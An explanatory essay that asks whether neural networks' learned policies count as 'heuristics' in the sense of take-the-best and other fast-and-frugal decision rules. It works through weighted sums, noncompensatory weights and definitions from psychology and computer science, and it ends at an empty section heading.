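# Are deep networks frugal? Fast-and-frugal heuristics and networks that combine many cues

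## Take-the-best, weighted sums and neural networks

Fast-and-frugal heuristics are simple rules for deciding from a small part of the available information. Psychologists proposed them as models of how people judge things they are unsure of, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The best known is take-the-best. A person using it goes through the relevant facts in order of reliability, stops at the first one that distinguishes the two options, and decides on that fact alone.

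Deep neural networks, the machine-learning systems behind image recognition and chatbots, seem to do the opposite. They multiply thousands of numbers by learned weights and add up the products, so many weak pieces of evidence can together outweigh a strong one. Researchers still often call what a trained network has learned "heuristics". The word covers several properties, and whether this use is confused depends on which one they mean.

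### Take-the-best

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) set out take-the-best in its standard form. It built on the work of Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time and knowledge "satisfice", accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking at them all. Take-the-best applies a similar idea to information by ending the search at the first fact that can decide the matter.

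Their test case was the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The task was to infer which of two cities is larger from nine yes/no facts about each, such as whether it has a major-league soccer team or a university. Each fact is a cue, a piece of information about an option that helps predict what the decision-maker wants to know.

Cues differ in how far one can trust them. The validity of a cue is how often it points to the right option in the cases where it tells the options apart. If one checks every pair in which one German city has a soccer team and the other has none, the city with the team is the larger in 87% of them, so the cue has a validity of 0.87. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, write this as

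v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of right inferences from that cue alone and W the number of wrong ones. Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither does, stay out of the count. A cue can therefore have a perfect validity and still be of little use. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00 in the German data, but it separates only 2% of the pairs.

Take-the-best consists of three rules:

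- Search rule: look up both options on the most valid cue not yet tried.
- Stopping rule: if one option has a positive value on that cue and the other does not, stop searching. Otherwise go on to the next cue.
- Decision rule: choose the option with the positive value. If no cue separates the options, guess.

*Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* (Volz and Gigerenzer, 2012) gives the example of judging whether Milan or Modena is larger. Someone who recalls that Milan is a state capital and Modena is not infers that Milan is larger and searches no further. The 1996 version of take-the-best has an earlier step, in which people who recognise only one of the two cities choose that one. The examples below assume that people recognise both.

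The rule is frugal in that it uses little information per decision. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying amounts of knowledge about the 83 cities. Each comparison involved up to 20 values, ten per city counting recognition as a cue, and take-the-best looked up 5.9 on average. It picked the larger city in 65.8% of comparisons, about as often as the best of the competing rules that used every value. That result comes from one set of cities and nine cues, but it gave psychologists a reason to take such a frugal rule seriously.

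### Tallying and the weighted additive rule

The usual alternatives to take-the-best look at all the cues. Tallying counts the cues favouring each option, gives every cue the same weight, and picks the option with the higher count. The weighted additive rule multiplies each cue by its importance, adds the results and picks the option with the larger sum. With validities as the weights, and cue values of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score of an option is

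score = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the option's value on cue i and vᵢ is the validity of that cue. Tallying is the special case in which all the weights are equal, as Bröder, Newell and Platzer (2010), in *Cue integration vs. exemplar-based reasoning in multi-attribute decisions from memory*, point out. Neither rule has a search or a stopping rule. In a comparison of 50 American cities by homelessness rate, Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues found that take-the-best and a similar one-cue rule looked up 2.4 cues or fewer on average, while the linear models used all six every time.

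Psychologists divide such rules by whether they allow trade-offs. A rule is compensatory if lesser cues can together overrule a more important cue that tells the options apart, and noncompensatory if they cannot. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* (Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger, 2014) illustrates the difference with a project leader hiring a research team. Using take-the-best, the leader compares applicants on the most important skill, such as experience with the topic, and considers the second skill only if several applicants tie on the first. Using the weighted additive rule, the leader scores every applicant on every criterion, so strong references can make up for limited experience.

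Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that people do not trade everything. Someone in deep financial trouble, for example, may refuse to kill a person to get out of it, however much money the killing would bring. Such a refusal can look like a defect because standard economic theory assumes that a large enough amount of one good always makes up for the loss of another.

Ignoring information and excluding trade-offs are separate properties. Take-the-best does both, whereas tallying ignores differences in validity between cues but allows two minor cues to outweigh a major one. Volz and Gigerenzer count tallying as a heuristic, so on their usage a rule need not exclude trade-offs to be one.

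### One pair of cities under three rules

Suppose four cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. City A has only the first cue, and City B has the other three.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | no | yes |

Take-the-best looks up the first cue, finds that A has it and B does not, and picks A without using the other three rows. Tallying picks B by 3 to 1. The weighted additive rule also picks B, because B scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 and A scores 0.9.

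If only one of the cues favouring B in the table remained, the weighted additive rule would pick A, because even the second cue has a lower weight than the first. Any two of B's cues are enough for the rule to pick B, since even the weakest pair has a combined weight of 1.3. Take-the-best picks A in all of these cases, and would still pick A if a hundred further cues of lower validity favoured B.

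Which answer is better depends on how the cues relate to one another. Raw validities are somewhat crude weights, because a cue with a validity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss but still adds half a point. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) scored their human participants against a benchmark that avoids this problem. It weights each cue by log(v / (1 − v)), which is zero at a validity of 0.5 and rises steeply as validity approaches 1. With these weights, city A scores 2.20 and city B scores 2.64, so B still wins. In odds, the first cue favours A by 9 to 1, and the other three together favour B by 14 to 1 (4 × 2.33 × 1.5). Combined, the cues favour B by 14 to 9, a probability of about 61%.

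The multiplication assumes that the three lesser cues are independent evidence. If they mostly repeat one another, as a university and a large student population would, then together they may provide little more evidence than the second cue alone. In that case, the second cue's odds of 4 to 1 are weaker than the 9 to 1 in favor of A, so A becomes the better guess and ignoring the lesser cues doesn't lead to a worse one.

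The pair is also useful to an experimenter, because the rules don't all predict the same choice. Ettlin and colleagues describe two ways to find out which rule a person uses. One is to look at which option the person chooses. Choosing A fits take-the-best, while choosing B leaves open whether the person tallied or weighted the cues. The other is to trace the steps that led to the choice. Experimenters often hide each cue value in a box on a screen and record which boxes the participant opens, and in what order. Someone using take-the-best should compare the options cue by cue and leave many boxes shut, while someone using the weighted additive rule should open nearly all of them, usually finishing one option before starting the next.

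The two kinds of evidence can point to different strategies. A person might open every box and then decide on the first cue alone, making the same choice as take-the-best but looking up more information. A neural network could also process every cue and base its output on only one.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, in a sequence of layers. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual formula for the output of one neuron:

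output = σ(w · x + b)

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ. A common σ replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the calculation from the first layer to the last is called the forward pass. In a network that chooses between options, the last layer scores each option, and the network normally chooses the one with the highest score.

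A single neuron without the nonlinear function is the weighted additive rule. With the four validities as weights and no bias, it gives city A a score of 0.9 and city B a score of 2.1. Adding more layers of the same kind would still produce only a weighted sum of the original inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A deep network needs the nonlinear function to compute anything else.

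A very small network shows how. Let it have two neurons in a middle ("hidden") layer and one at the output, and let it score each city separately from the four cues x₁ to x₄:

h₁ = max(0, x₁)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)

score = 1.5h₁ + h₂

City A has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, for a score of 1.5. City B has h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, for a score of 2, and wins. If B loses one of its three cues, its score drops to 1 and A wins. If B loses two, its score drops to 0, and its remaining cue has no effect on the score.

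Trade-offs arise when the network adds evidence from different cues into one total, because more of one can then make up for less of another. In the weighted additive rule, the rate of exchange is fixed, with the fourth cue always worth two thirds of the first. In the small network, the rate varies. The fourth cue adds a full point to a city's score if the city has the second or third cue, and nothing if it has neither. In effect, the second hidden neuron detects whether a city has more than one of the lesser cues. This property is a feature, meaning something about the input that a network represents internally and uses in later computation.

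Gigerenzer and Goldstein contrasted neural networks with take-the-best. They called nonlinear networks "compensatory in nature" and grouped them with multiple regression, as models that weight and combine every piece of information. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but we can't infer from it how any particular trained network chooses, because even a plain weighted sum can make exactly the same choices as take-the-best if its weights fall off steeply enough.

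The forward pass has no counterpart to the search and stopping rules. In the fully connected design that *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes, every neuron in a layer receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. The example code in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) loops through every layer in order. The small network above needs eight multiplications in its hidden layer and two at the output for each city, or 20 for any pair. Some of the network's weights are zero, but a standard program multiplies by them anyway. Take-the-best chooses between the same two cities after looking up two cue values.

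Large systems follow the same pattern. According to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a language model usually runs every layer for every word or word fragment it produces, so "the" in a stock phrase takes as much computation as the last digit of a calculation. *Looped World Models* (2026) reviews some exceptions, designs that can halt at an intermediate layer once the network's confidence is high enough. These come closest to a stopping rule, but the first layer has usually taken in the whole input before the network halts, so skipping later layers saves computation without reducing the number of cues consulted.

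### Training, policies and language models

Real networks get their weights from training, unlike the small network above, whose weights were chosen arbitrarily. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and the training program repeatedly shifts every weight and bias a little in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it often finds good settings but isn't guaranteed to find the best ones. Backpropagation, which works out all the shifts together, made gradient descent practical for large networks. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains that backpropagation keeps the amount of computation in one training step proportional to the amount needed to compute the prediction.

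Take-the-best also has to learn from examples, but it needs much less information from them, because it only counts the right and wrong inferences for each cue separately and then ranks the cues. Training a network adjusts all its weights jointly, so a cue's weight depends on what the other cues supply. A highly valid cue can end up with a small weight if it is redundant.

Two kinds of trained network matter most for the comparison with heuristics. A policy is a learned mapping from what a system observes to what it does, such as a network that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle. A language model is a network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that might come next. It generates text by choosing one, adding it to the text and running the forward pass again.

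*Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) describes heuristics as efficient processes that "ignore part of the information". A standard forward pass through a neural network includes every input in its sums. In what sense, then, could a network be heuristic?

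## Does ignoring information define a heuristic?

The argument that "heuristic" is the wrong word for what a network has learned has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A heuristic ignores part of the available information.
2. A trained network uses all of it.
3. So a trained network's policy is not a heuristic.

If the argument is right, researchers who use the word make a category mistake. They put a thing into a class that nothing of its kind can belong to, as when someone asks how much the number seven weighs.

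The first premise comes from psychologists who study fast-and-frugal heuristics. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier define a heuristic as a strategy that ignores some information in order to decide more quickly, more frugally or more accurately than more complex methods would. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that a mind that ignores some information can handle uncertainty better than one that tries to process everything. The second premise comes from the network's forward pass, in which every input enters the sums.

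The conclusion follows only if "ignoring information" means the same thing in both premises, and psychologists use the phrase for several things. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, describe a decision tree that sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions, one of which is whether the patient is older than 62.5. The tree leaves out every other measurement the hospital might take. It also drops detail from the measurements it uses, since a patient of 63 and a patient of 90 give the same answer to the question about age. It also never weighs the answers against one another, and it may stop after the first.

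A neural network can ignore information in only one of these ways. A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero outputs zero whether the total is −0.1 or −50, even though every input went into the total.

### The main definitions

The word "heuristic" is older than the research on take-the-best. In the university course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Helmert (2025) traces it to the Greek for "I find" and credits the mathematician George Pólya's book *How to Solve It* (1945) with making it popular. Pólya was interested in ways of discovering a solution, such as drawing a diagram or working backwards from the answer. A person can use these methods without ignoring any information.

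Psychologists shifted the emphasis to saving effort. In *Heuristics Made Easy*, Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) start from Herbert Simon's description of heuristics as "methods for arriving at satisfactory solutions with modest amounts of computation". To make "modest" precise, they compare heuristics with the weighted additive rule, which requires a person to do five things. A heuristic relaxes at least one of these requirements.

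| What the weighted additive rule demands | How a heuristic relaxes the demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify every cue | Examine fewer cues | Take-the-best stops at the first cue that tells the options apart |
| Recall and store the cue values | Use values that are easier to retrieve or store | Remember that a Mini Cooper beats a Hummer on fuel economy, but not by how much |
| Assess the weight of each cue | Simplify the weights | Tallying gives every cue the same weight |
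| Add up the weighted values of each option | Integrate less information | Satisficing checks each cue against a minimum and never forms a total |
| Compare all the options | Examine fewer options | Consider only the first two phone companies that come to mind |

Each kind of saving can occur without the others. A person who satisfices may check every cue of an option and still save the work of adding them up. But this definition requires some saving, so a method that takes as much effort as the weighted additive rule is not a heuristic. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier would also accept as a heuristic a method that ignores information purely to improve accuracy.

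A third definition comes from the account of attribute substitution that Kahneman developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick and presents in the online text of his 2002 Nobel lecture (Kahneman, 2018). On this account, a person uses a heuristic when they have to assess one attribute of a thing but instead assess a related one that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone who has to estimate what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may instead judge how easily they can think of quick break-ups.

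This definition excludes anchoring, the pull of a recently mentioned number on a person's estimate, although Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named anchoring as one of their three original heuristics. It also includes some visual illusions. For example, two horses drawn the same size on the page can look unequal because observers report how big the horses seem in the scene.

An error alone does not show that a person has substituted one attribute for another. In an experiment published in 1973, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., and a list of nine fields of study. One group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another estimated how many students each field had. The experimenters had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, so the two sets of judgments were negatively correlated (−0.65).

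A third group ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters told them that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful validity, which was a good reason to go by the sizes of the fields. Their rankings still had a correlation of 0.97 with the rankings by resemblance.

Computer scientists use "heuristic" in two further senses. Helmert describes the general one as a rule of thumb or inexact algorithm, meaning a method that does not guarantee the best answer. The other comes from search, where a program looks for a path from a starting state to a goal, such as a route through a road network or the moves that solve a puzzle. The textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions* defines a heuristic function h(n) as one that estimates the cost of the cheapest path from a point n in the search to the goal. For a road route, this could be the straight-line distance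 to the destination. Helmert notes that any function can serve as a heuristic in this sense, though the search is more efficient if the estimates are close to the true distances.

The two senses do not always apply together. In route-finding, a heuristic function is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining distance. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road is shorter than a straight line. The search algorithm A* always extends the path with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. With an admissible function, it is guaranteed to find the shortest route on any finite road map, even though the estimate is inexact.

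### Tallying as a counterexample

Tallying is hard to reconcile with the first premise because it uses every cue and allows trade-offs. Volz and Gigerenzer still count it as a heuristic, as do Shah and Oppenheimer. If they are right, a heuristic can use every cue and allow trade-offs.

A defender of the premise can answer that tallying ignores how valid each cue is. This is fair and fits the wording of Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's definition, but it widens "information" to include general knowledge about the cues as well as their values for the two options being compared.

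The wider meaning makes the second premise harder to establish. Suppose two neurons have no nonlinear function. The first has four equal positive weights, so it is tallying. The second has weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so it is the weighted additive rule. Both use all four cues, and an ordinary program performs the same number of multiplications for each. If tallying is a heuristic and the weighted additive rule is not, then only the weights learned in training determine which of these neurons is a heuristic, and knowing that a neuron sums all its inputs is not enough to classify it.

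A definition that requires heuristics to skip cues would exclude tallying. It would restore the simple form of the first premise, but that premise gets its authority from a research tradition that counts tallying as a heuristic. The definition would therefore be a proposal for how to use the word, and researchers who call networks heuristic could reject it without making a mistake.

Ignoring information also differs from lacking it. A person who tallies cues is ignoring their validities if she knows them, but not if she never had the chance to learn them. Similarly, if two cues always occurred together in a network's training examples, the examples contain no information about which cue is the better guide, so a network that treats them alike is not ignoring any such information.

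### What "uses all the information" can mean

The second premise runs together several claims about a trained network:

- **Every input enters the computation.** This is true of a standard forward pass by design.
- **Every input can change the output.** Zero weights make this false, and so can the nonlinear function. In the small network described earlier, a city that had only one of the three lesser cues got the same score as a city with none.
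- **The choice usually depends on many inputs.** Thousands of inputs might each shift the scores slightly while a handful decide nearly every choice.
- **Lesser cues can together overrule a more important one.** A weighted sum permits this for some sets of weights and rules it out for others.
- **The weights reflect how useful each cue is.** A network can do well on its training examples while making little use of a cue that would have helped elsewhere.

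Only the claim that every input enters the computation follows from the network's design. The other claims are empirical, and an experimenter can test them by deleting or altering parts of the input to see whether the choice changes, or by comparing each cue's influence with its validity. The results could differ between networks, and a network could be compensatory while depending on very few inputs.

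None of these claims is about saving computation, because a standard program does the multiplications even for inputs that don't affect the choice.

"Ignoring" also needs to be restricted to information that would have helped the network find the right label, because every classifier discards some of its input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. A classifier reduces these to one of a thousand labels, and even a perfect classifier would have to discard the position of most blades of grass.

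Another problem is deciding what counts as one cue. Shah and Oppenheimer point out that sportscasters rate players on "athleticism", which one can break down into speed, strength and height. They warn against inventing a "utility heuristic", in which a person considers only one cue, the total utility of each option. That person would appear extremely frugal, but only because calculating the cue already involved all the weighing and adding.

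The warning applies to deep networks. The last layer of an image classifier might choose "dog" based on one feature, such as a fur detector, and that feature might in turn depend on thousands of pixels. Whether the network decides for one reason or combines thousands of cues depends on whether we count the features or the pixels as cues.

For people, Shah and Oppenheimer treat something as a basic cue if ordinary perception and thought routinely produce it anyway. A feeling of outrage qualifies, even though it depends on who was hurt and how badly. This test works because people form some impressions easily and others only with effort. A standard forward pass computes every feature for every image, so the test would admit all of them as basic cues, including the final score for "dog". That score is the network's version of total utility, which the test should exclude. Anyone who counts the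 cues a network uses therefore has to specify the layer.

### One image classifier under five definitions

A network can learn from labelled photographs to sort pictures into a thousand kinds of object, including cows. Whether its policy is a heuristic depends on how heuristics are defined.

| What makes a method a heuristic | Does the classifier qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores part of the information in order to be faster, more frugal or more accurate | Its design does not settle the matter | Every pixel enters the sums, but the trained weights may leave many useful ones with no influence |
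| It takes less effort than the weighted additive rule | No | It takes in every pixel, weights and adds over many layers, and scores all thousand labels |
| It answers an easier question in place of the one asked | Only if tests show a substitution | It may be responding to grass instead of cows |
| It does not guarantee the best answer | Yes | It mislabels some photographs |
| It estimates the distance to a goal in a search | No | A label is not an estimate of distance |

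Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's definition also leaves the first verdict open because it mentions an aim. A doctor who asks only three questions may be trying to save time. The people who trained the classifier usually didn't intend it to ignore any part of the picture, and gradient descent only lowers the loss. One could drop the aim and ask only whether ignoring information makes the network faster or more accurate. On that reading, a network that ignores useful pixels without gaining speed or accuracy is just a worse classifier and isn't using a heuristic.

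The conclusion that a deep network doesn't reduce effort depends on what the network is compared with. Shah and Oppenheimer concede that some readers may find their choice of the weighted additive rule arbitrary, but they defend it as the traditional standard for rational choice. A forward pass could take considerably less computation than a program that compares each new photograph with every one of millions of stored examples.

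Attribute substitution is defined in terms of what comes to mind, yet it fits networks better than one might expect. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network that detects grass will reach almost as low a loss as one that detects cows. Kahneman describes people who substitute as failing to notice that they are answering a different question from the one they intended. This part of the account does not fit a classifier, because the intended question belongs to the people who built it.

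The Tom W. experiment suggests a way to test for such a substitution. An experimenter would collect photographs of cows without grass and of grass without cows, such as cows on beaches and empty meadows, and compare the network's scores for "cow" with the amount of grass in each picture. A correlation close to 1 would be good evidence that the network had substituted grass for cows, while a modest correlation would show only that grass is one of its cues.

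Shah and Oppenheimer criticise some psychological work for missing this difference. People tend to judge the things they like to be more familiar, and psychologists have explained this "warm glow" effect as attribute substitution. But liking accounts for only a modest part of the variation in familiarity ratings, so it cannot be the only thing people go by. Similarly, a study that finds a network responding to backgrounds does not thereby show that the network relies on backgrounds alone. Even complete substitution would not make the classifier a heuristic by Shah and Oppenheimer's definition, because looking for grass takes as much computation as looking for cows.

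Ignoring information is irrelevant to the search definition of a heuristic. If someone trained a network similar to the classifier to estimate how many moves a scrambled puzzle is from its solution, and used that estimate to guide a search, the network would be a heuristic function in the strict technical sense. Its layers could perform the same kind of arithmetic as the classifier's.

### Does the broad sense exclude anything?

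The only plain "yes" in the table is for the broadest definition, a method without a guarantee. This definition still excludes some methods. Long division always gives the right answer if carried out correctly, and a program that searches every possible continuation of a game of tic-tac-toe never chooses a losing move when a better one exists. Chess is also finite, so an exhaustive search would find the best move in principle, but there are far too many positions to search. Calling a chess program heuristic is therefore informative, because it means the program does not search exhaustively.

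Recognising cows is different because nobody has a definition of a cow in terms of pixel values, so nobody can write down an exact procedure for it. No method of labelling photographs, including human eyesight, is guaranteed to be correct. Calling the classifier a heuristic is therefore accurate, but it doesn't distinguish the classifier from any alternative.

If a heuristic is any method that isn't guaranteed to be right, the term does not even distinguish take-the-best from its rivals. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's test with German cities, the best of the rules that used every cue value still chose the wrong city in about a third of the comparisons. The weighted additive rule isn't guaranteed to be right about cities either, so it would also be a heuristic. Psychologists who want to contrast heuristics with the weighted additive rule need a definition that excludes it.

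Shah and Oppenheimer think loose use of the word "heuristic" has already done damage in psychology. They list a brand name heuristic, a price heuristic, a scarcity heuristic and many more, most of which amount to a cue that people respond to. Researchers had often not shown that responding to the cue saved any effort, and the label made them think they understood more than they did. Researchers could just as easily list a "grass heuristic" and a "fur heuristic" for image classifiers without finding out what else the networks respond to.

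van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) make a related complaint about explanations in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*. They discuss cognitive scientists who propose that a mental ability consists in computing some function, then discover that the function is intractable, meaning roughly that no method could compute it in a realistic time for large inputs. Many of these scientists respond that people compute it with heuristics. van Rooij and her co-authors call such explanations dysfunctional and recommend revising the claim about which function people compute. One reason to agree is that a method that gives a different answer from the function on some inputs is computing a different function, which the explanation has yet to identify. Likewise, "the network recognises cows heuristically" does not specify what the network responds to. A more specific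 hypothesis would be that the network scores a picture as a cow in proportion to the grass in it, which a few photographs of cows on beaches could refute.

One defence of the broad usage is that a word can be useful without a strict definition. *Do Heuristics Exhaust the Methods of Discovery?* (2018) treats "heuristic" as a family resemblance concept, like "game", whose instances share overlapping similarities but no single property common to all. The paper compares heuristics with algorithmic discovery, in which an explicit procedure produces new generalisations in a finite number of steps. A reviewer had objected that algorithmic discovery was more commonly called heuristics, which gives some idea of how broadly the word is used.

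If "heuristic" is a family resemblance concept, the first premise is false, because no single property, including ignoring information, is necessary. But the label also becomes less informative, because it doesn't specify which of the family's properties a network has. One way to tighten the usage would be to require every heuristic to have its own mechanism. Herman (2022), in *What our Explanatory Expectations of Cognitive Heuristics Should Be*, argues that cognitive psychologists are wrong to presume that Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics meet this requirement. On that view, someone can call a network's behaviour heuristic without finding a separate circuit for it, and failing to find one would not refute them.

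The broad sense of "heuristic" is most useful where there is a definite alternative. Researchers who describe a language model's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics" can compare it with the ordinary procedure for addition, and people who contrast heuristics with planning are claiming that a system chooses its actions without first working out the consequences. Both claims could turn out to be false. Image classification has no exact procedure to compare against, so calling a classifier heuristic requires a different contrast, such as between a network that uses most of the helpful cues in a picture and one that uses only a few.

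## When a weighted sum decides like a one-cue rule

A weighted sum can produce exactly the same choices as take-the-best if its weights fall off steeply enough. How steeply they must fall depends on whether the cues are yes/no or graded. With flatter weights the two rules could differ, but perhaps only on rare comparisons.

### Noncompensatory weights

The mathematician Laura Martignon and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage found a condition under which the agreement is complete. Take a set of yes/no cues with positive weights, and list the weights from largest to smallest. The weights are noncompensatory if each one is larger than the sum of all those after it:

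wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₙ

The weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 meet the condition because each is larger than the sum of those after it (1 > 0.875, 0.5 > 0.375 and 0.25 > 0.125). According to the theorem, a weighted sum with weights like these always agrees with a rule that checks the cues one at a time, from the largest weight to the smallest, and decides by the first cue that differs between the options. That rule is take-the-best if the cues have the same order by weight as by validity.

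Gigerenzer and colleagues call the theorem "easily proved", and the proof takes only a few lines. Let dᵢ be option A's value on cue i minus option B's. With yes/no cues, dᵢ can only be 1, 0 or −1, and the weighted sum picks A if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0

Let cue m be the first cue on which the options differ, and suppose A has it and B does not. The cues before m add nothing to the total, because the options are equal on them. Cue m adds wₘ. At worst for A, B has every remaining cue and A has none, which subtracts wₘ₊₁ + … + wₙ. This is less than wₘ by the condition on the weights, so the total stays above zero and the weighted sum picks A, as the one-cue rule does. If B has cue m instead, the same argument shows that both rules pick B. If the options do not differ on any cue, the total is zero and both rules guess.

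Binary numbers work the same way. Multiplying the four weights by eight gives 8, 4, 2 and 1, the place values of a four-digit binary number. Adding up an option's weights is therefore like reading its row of yeses and noes as a binary number, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The larger of two binary numbers is the one with a 1 at the first digit where they differ, whatever digits follow, so 1000 is larger than 0111.

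The two cities compared earlier have these profiles, with only the first cue present for City A and only the other three for City B. With the validities as weights, B won by 2.1 to 0.9. With the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, A wins by 1 to 0.875. A neuron without a nonlinear function does the same multiplications and additions with either set of weights, so its architecture is equally compensatory in both cases, but its decisions are noncompensatory only with the second set.

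The condition is also necessary if the two rules must agree on every possible pair. Suppose some weight is smaller than the sum of the weights after it. If A has only that cue and B has all the later ones, the weighted sum picks B, but the one-cue rule picks A.

The condition is very hard to meet when there are many cues. Working up from the smallest weight, the minimum weight allowed roughly doubles with each further cue, so with a thousand cues the largest weight has to be more than 10³⁰⁰ times the smallest. Many networks store their weights as 32-bit numbers, which only run from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸. A single layer that gives some weight to each of a thousand yes/no inputs therefore cannot be noncompensatory in the strict sense. The condition is easier to meet in a later layer that adds up a few features.

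### Graded cues

The proof relies on the cues having yes/no values, because any lead on the first cue is then a full point. Suppose that cues can take any value from 0 to 1 and that the first two have weights of 1 and 0.5. Option A leads by 0.1 on the first cue, and option B leads by 0.5 on the second. A's lead contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and B's contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the weighted sum picks B. A rule that decides on the first cue that differs picks A because it ignores the size of the lead.

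Steeper weights help only if leads have a minimum size. If cue values come in steps of a tenth, the smallest possible lead is 0.1 and the largest is 1, so each weight has to be more than ten times the sum of the weights after it, as in 1, 0.09, 0.008. If cue values can be arbitrarily close together, no finite weights are steep enough.

Neural networks mostly process graded values, such as the brightness of pixels and the outputs of neurons, but they can turn these into all-or-none values before adding them up. Bhatia's (2015) *Choice Rules and Accumulator Networks* describes a model of human choice that can do this. One layer represents each option's value on each attribute, and a second layer accumulates a preference for each option until one reaches a threshold. Units that represent different options on the same attribute inhibit one another. If the inhibition is strong enough, the first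 layer passes on only which option is best on that attribute, not by how much.

Bhatia's small recurrent network can imitate a one-cue-at-a-time rule, tallying, or a rule that adds up unweighted attribute values, depending on the strengths of its connections. Bhatia designed the network for this purpose, so it doesn't show that training a deep network would produce any of these rules.

### Concentrated weights can still be compensatory

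Weights can be concentrated on a few cues without being noncompensatory. A common measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) defines it by sorting the weights from smallest to largest and plotting the cumulative share of the total weight against the share of the cues. Equal weights give a diagonal line, and the more unequal the weights are, the further the curve falls below it. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

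*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) gives a formula for it. With n weights sorted in ascending order, and sₖ as the share of the total that the k-th weight makes up,

G = 1 − 2 × Σ sₖ (n − k + 0.5) / n

For the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), the shares in ascending order are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The multipliers (n − k + 0.5) / n are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, so the sum is 0.25 and G is 0.50. For (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125), the sum is about 0.31 and G is 0.38.

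| Weights | Gini coefficient | Noncompensatory? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 1, 0.9, 0.2, 0 | 0.44 | No |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | No |

The only noncompensatory weights in the table have the second-lowest coefficient. With the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), the second cue can cancel the first, and the choice is then a guess. With (1, 0.9, 0.2, 0), the second and third cues can together outweigh the first, 1.1 to 1.

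The gap between the two properties can be much wider in a large network. If 100 of 1,000 inputs have equal weights and the other 900 have zero weight, the Gini coefficient is 0.90, yet the 100 inputs trade off against one another without restriction. A high coefficient is evidence that a network depends on few of its cues, which is one kind of frugality, but not that it decides without trade-offs among those cues. This distinction matters for networks trained with a penalty on complexity.

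### How often the first cue agrees with the sum

Noncompensatory weights guarantee that the two kinds of rule agree on every possible pair of options, but people and machines compare only some of those pairs. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek (2013) measured how often the rules agree in practice.

The study used 51 datasets from fields including biology, economics, medicine and sport, each with 12 to 601 objects described by 3 to 21 attributes. The task was always to predict which of two objects had the higher value on some criterion, such as which of two houses would bring the higher return. Şimşek fitted a weighted sum to the data with a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, always leaving out the two objects being compared. Şimşek then repeated this with simplified data that recorded only whether each numerical attribute was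 above or below the median.

Noncompensatory weights were uncommon. In the yes/no data, on average, 17% of a dataset's fitted models had them, and in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1% did. Gigerenzer and colleagues had found them in 4 of 20 environments, a similar proportion.

Yet the weighted sum usually made the same choice as the most important cue on which the two objects differed. In the median dataset, the cue and the sum agreed in 96% of comparisons with yes/no data and 85% with numerical data. The lowest figures for any dataset were 77% and 49%. Deciding on that cue alone therefore lost little accuracy. In the median dataset, the one-cue rule's accuracy was within half a percent of the sum's with yes/no data and 96% of the sum's with numerical data.

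Şimşek's study shows that a rule can reproduce most of a weighted sum's decisions from a small part of the information. Its figures do not measure how well take-the-best would do, because the study's one-cue rule took the order and direction of its cues from the fitted sum, whereas take-the-best orders cues by their validity.

### Dominance and cumulative dominance

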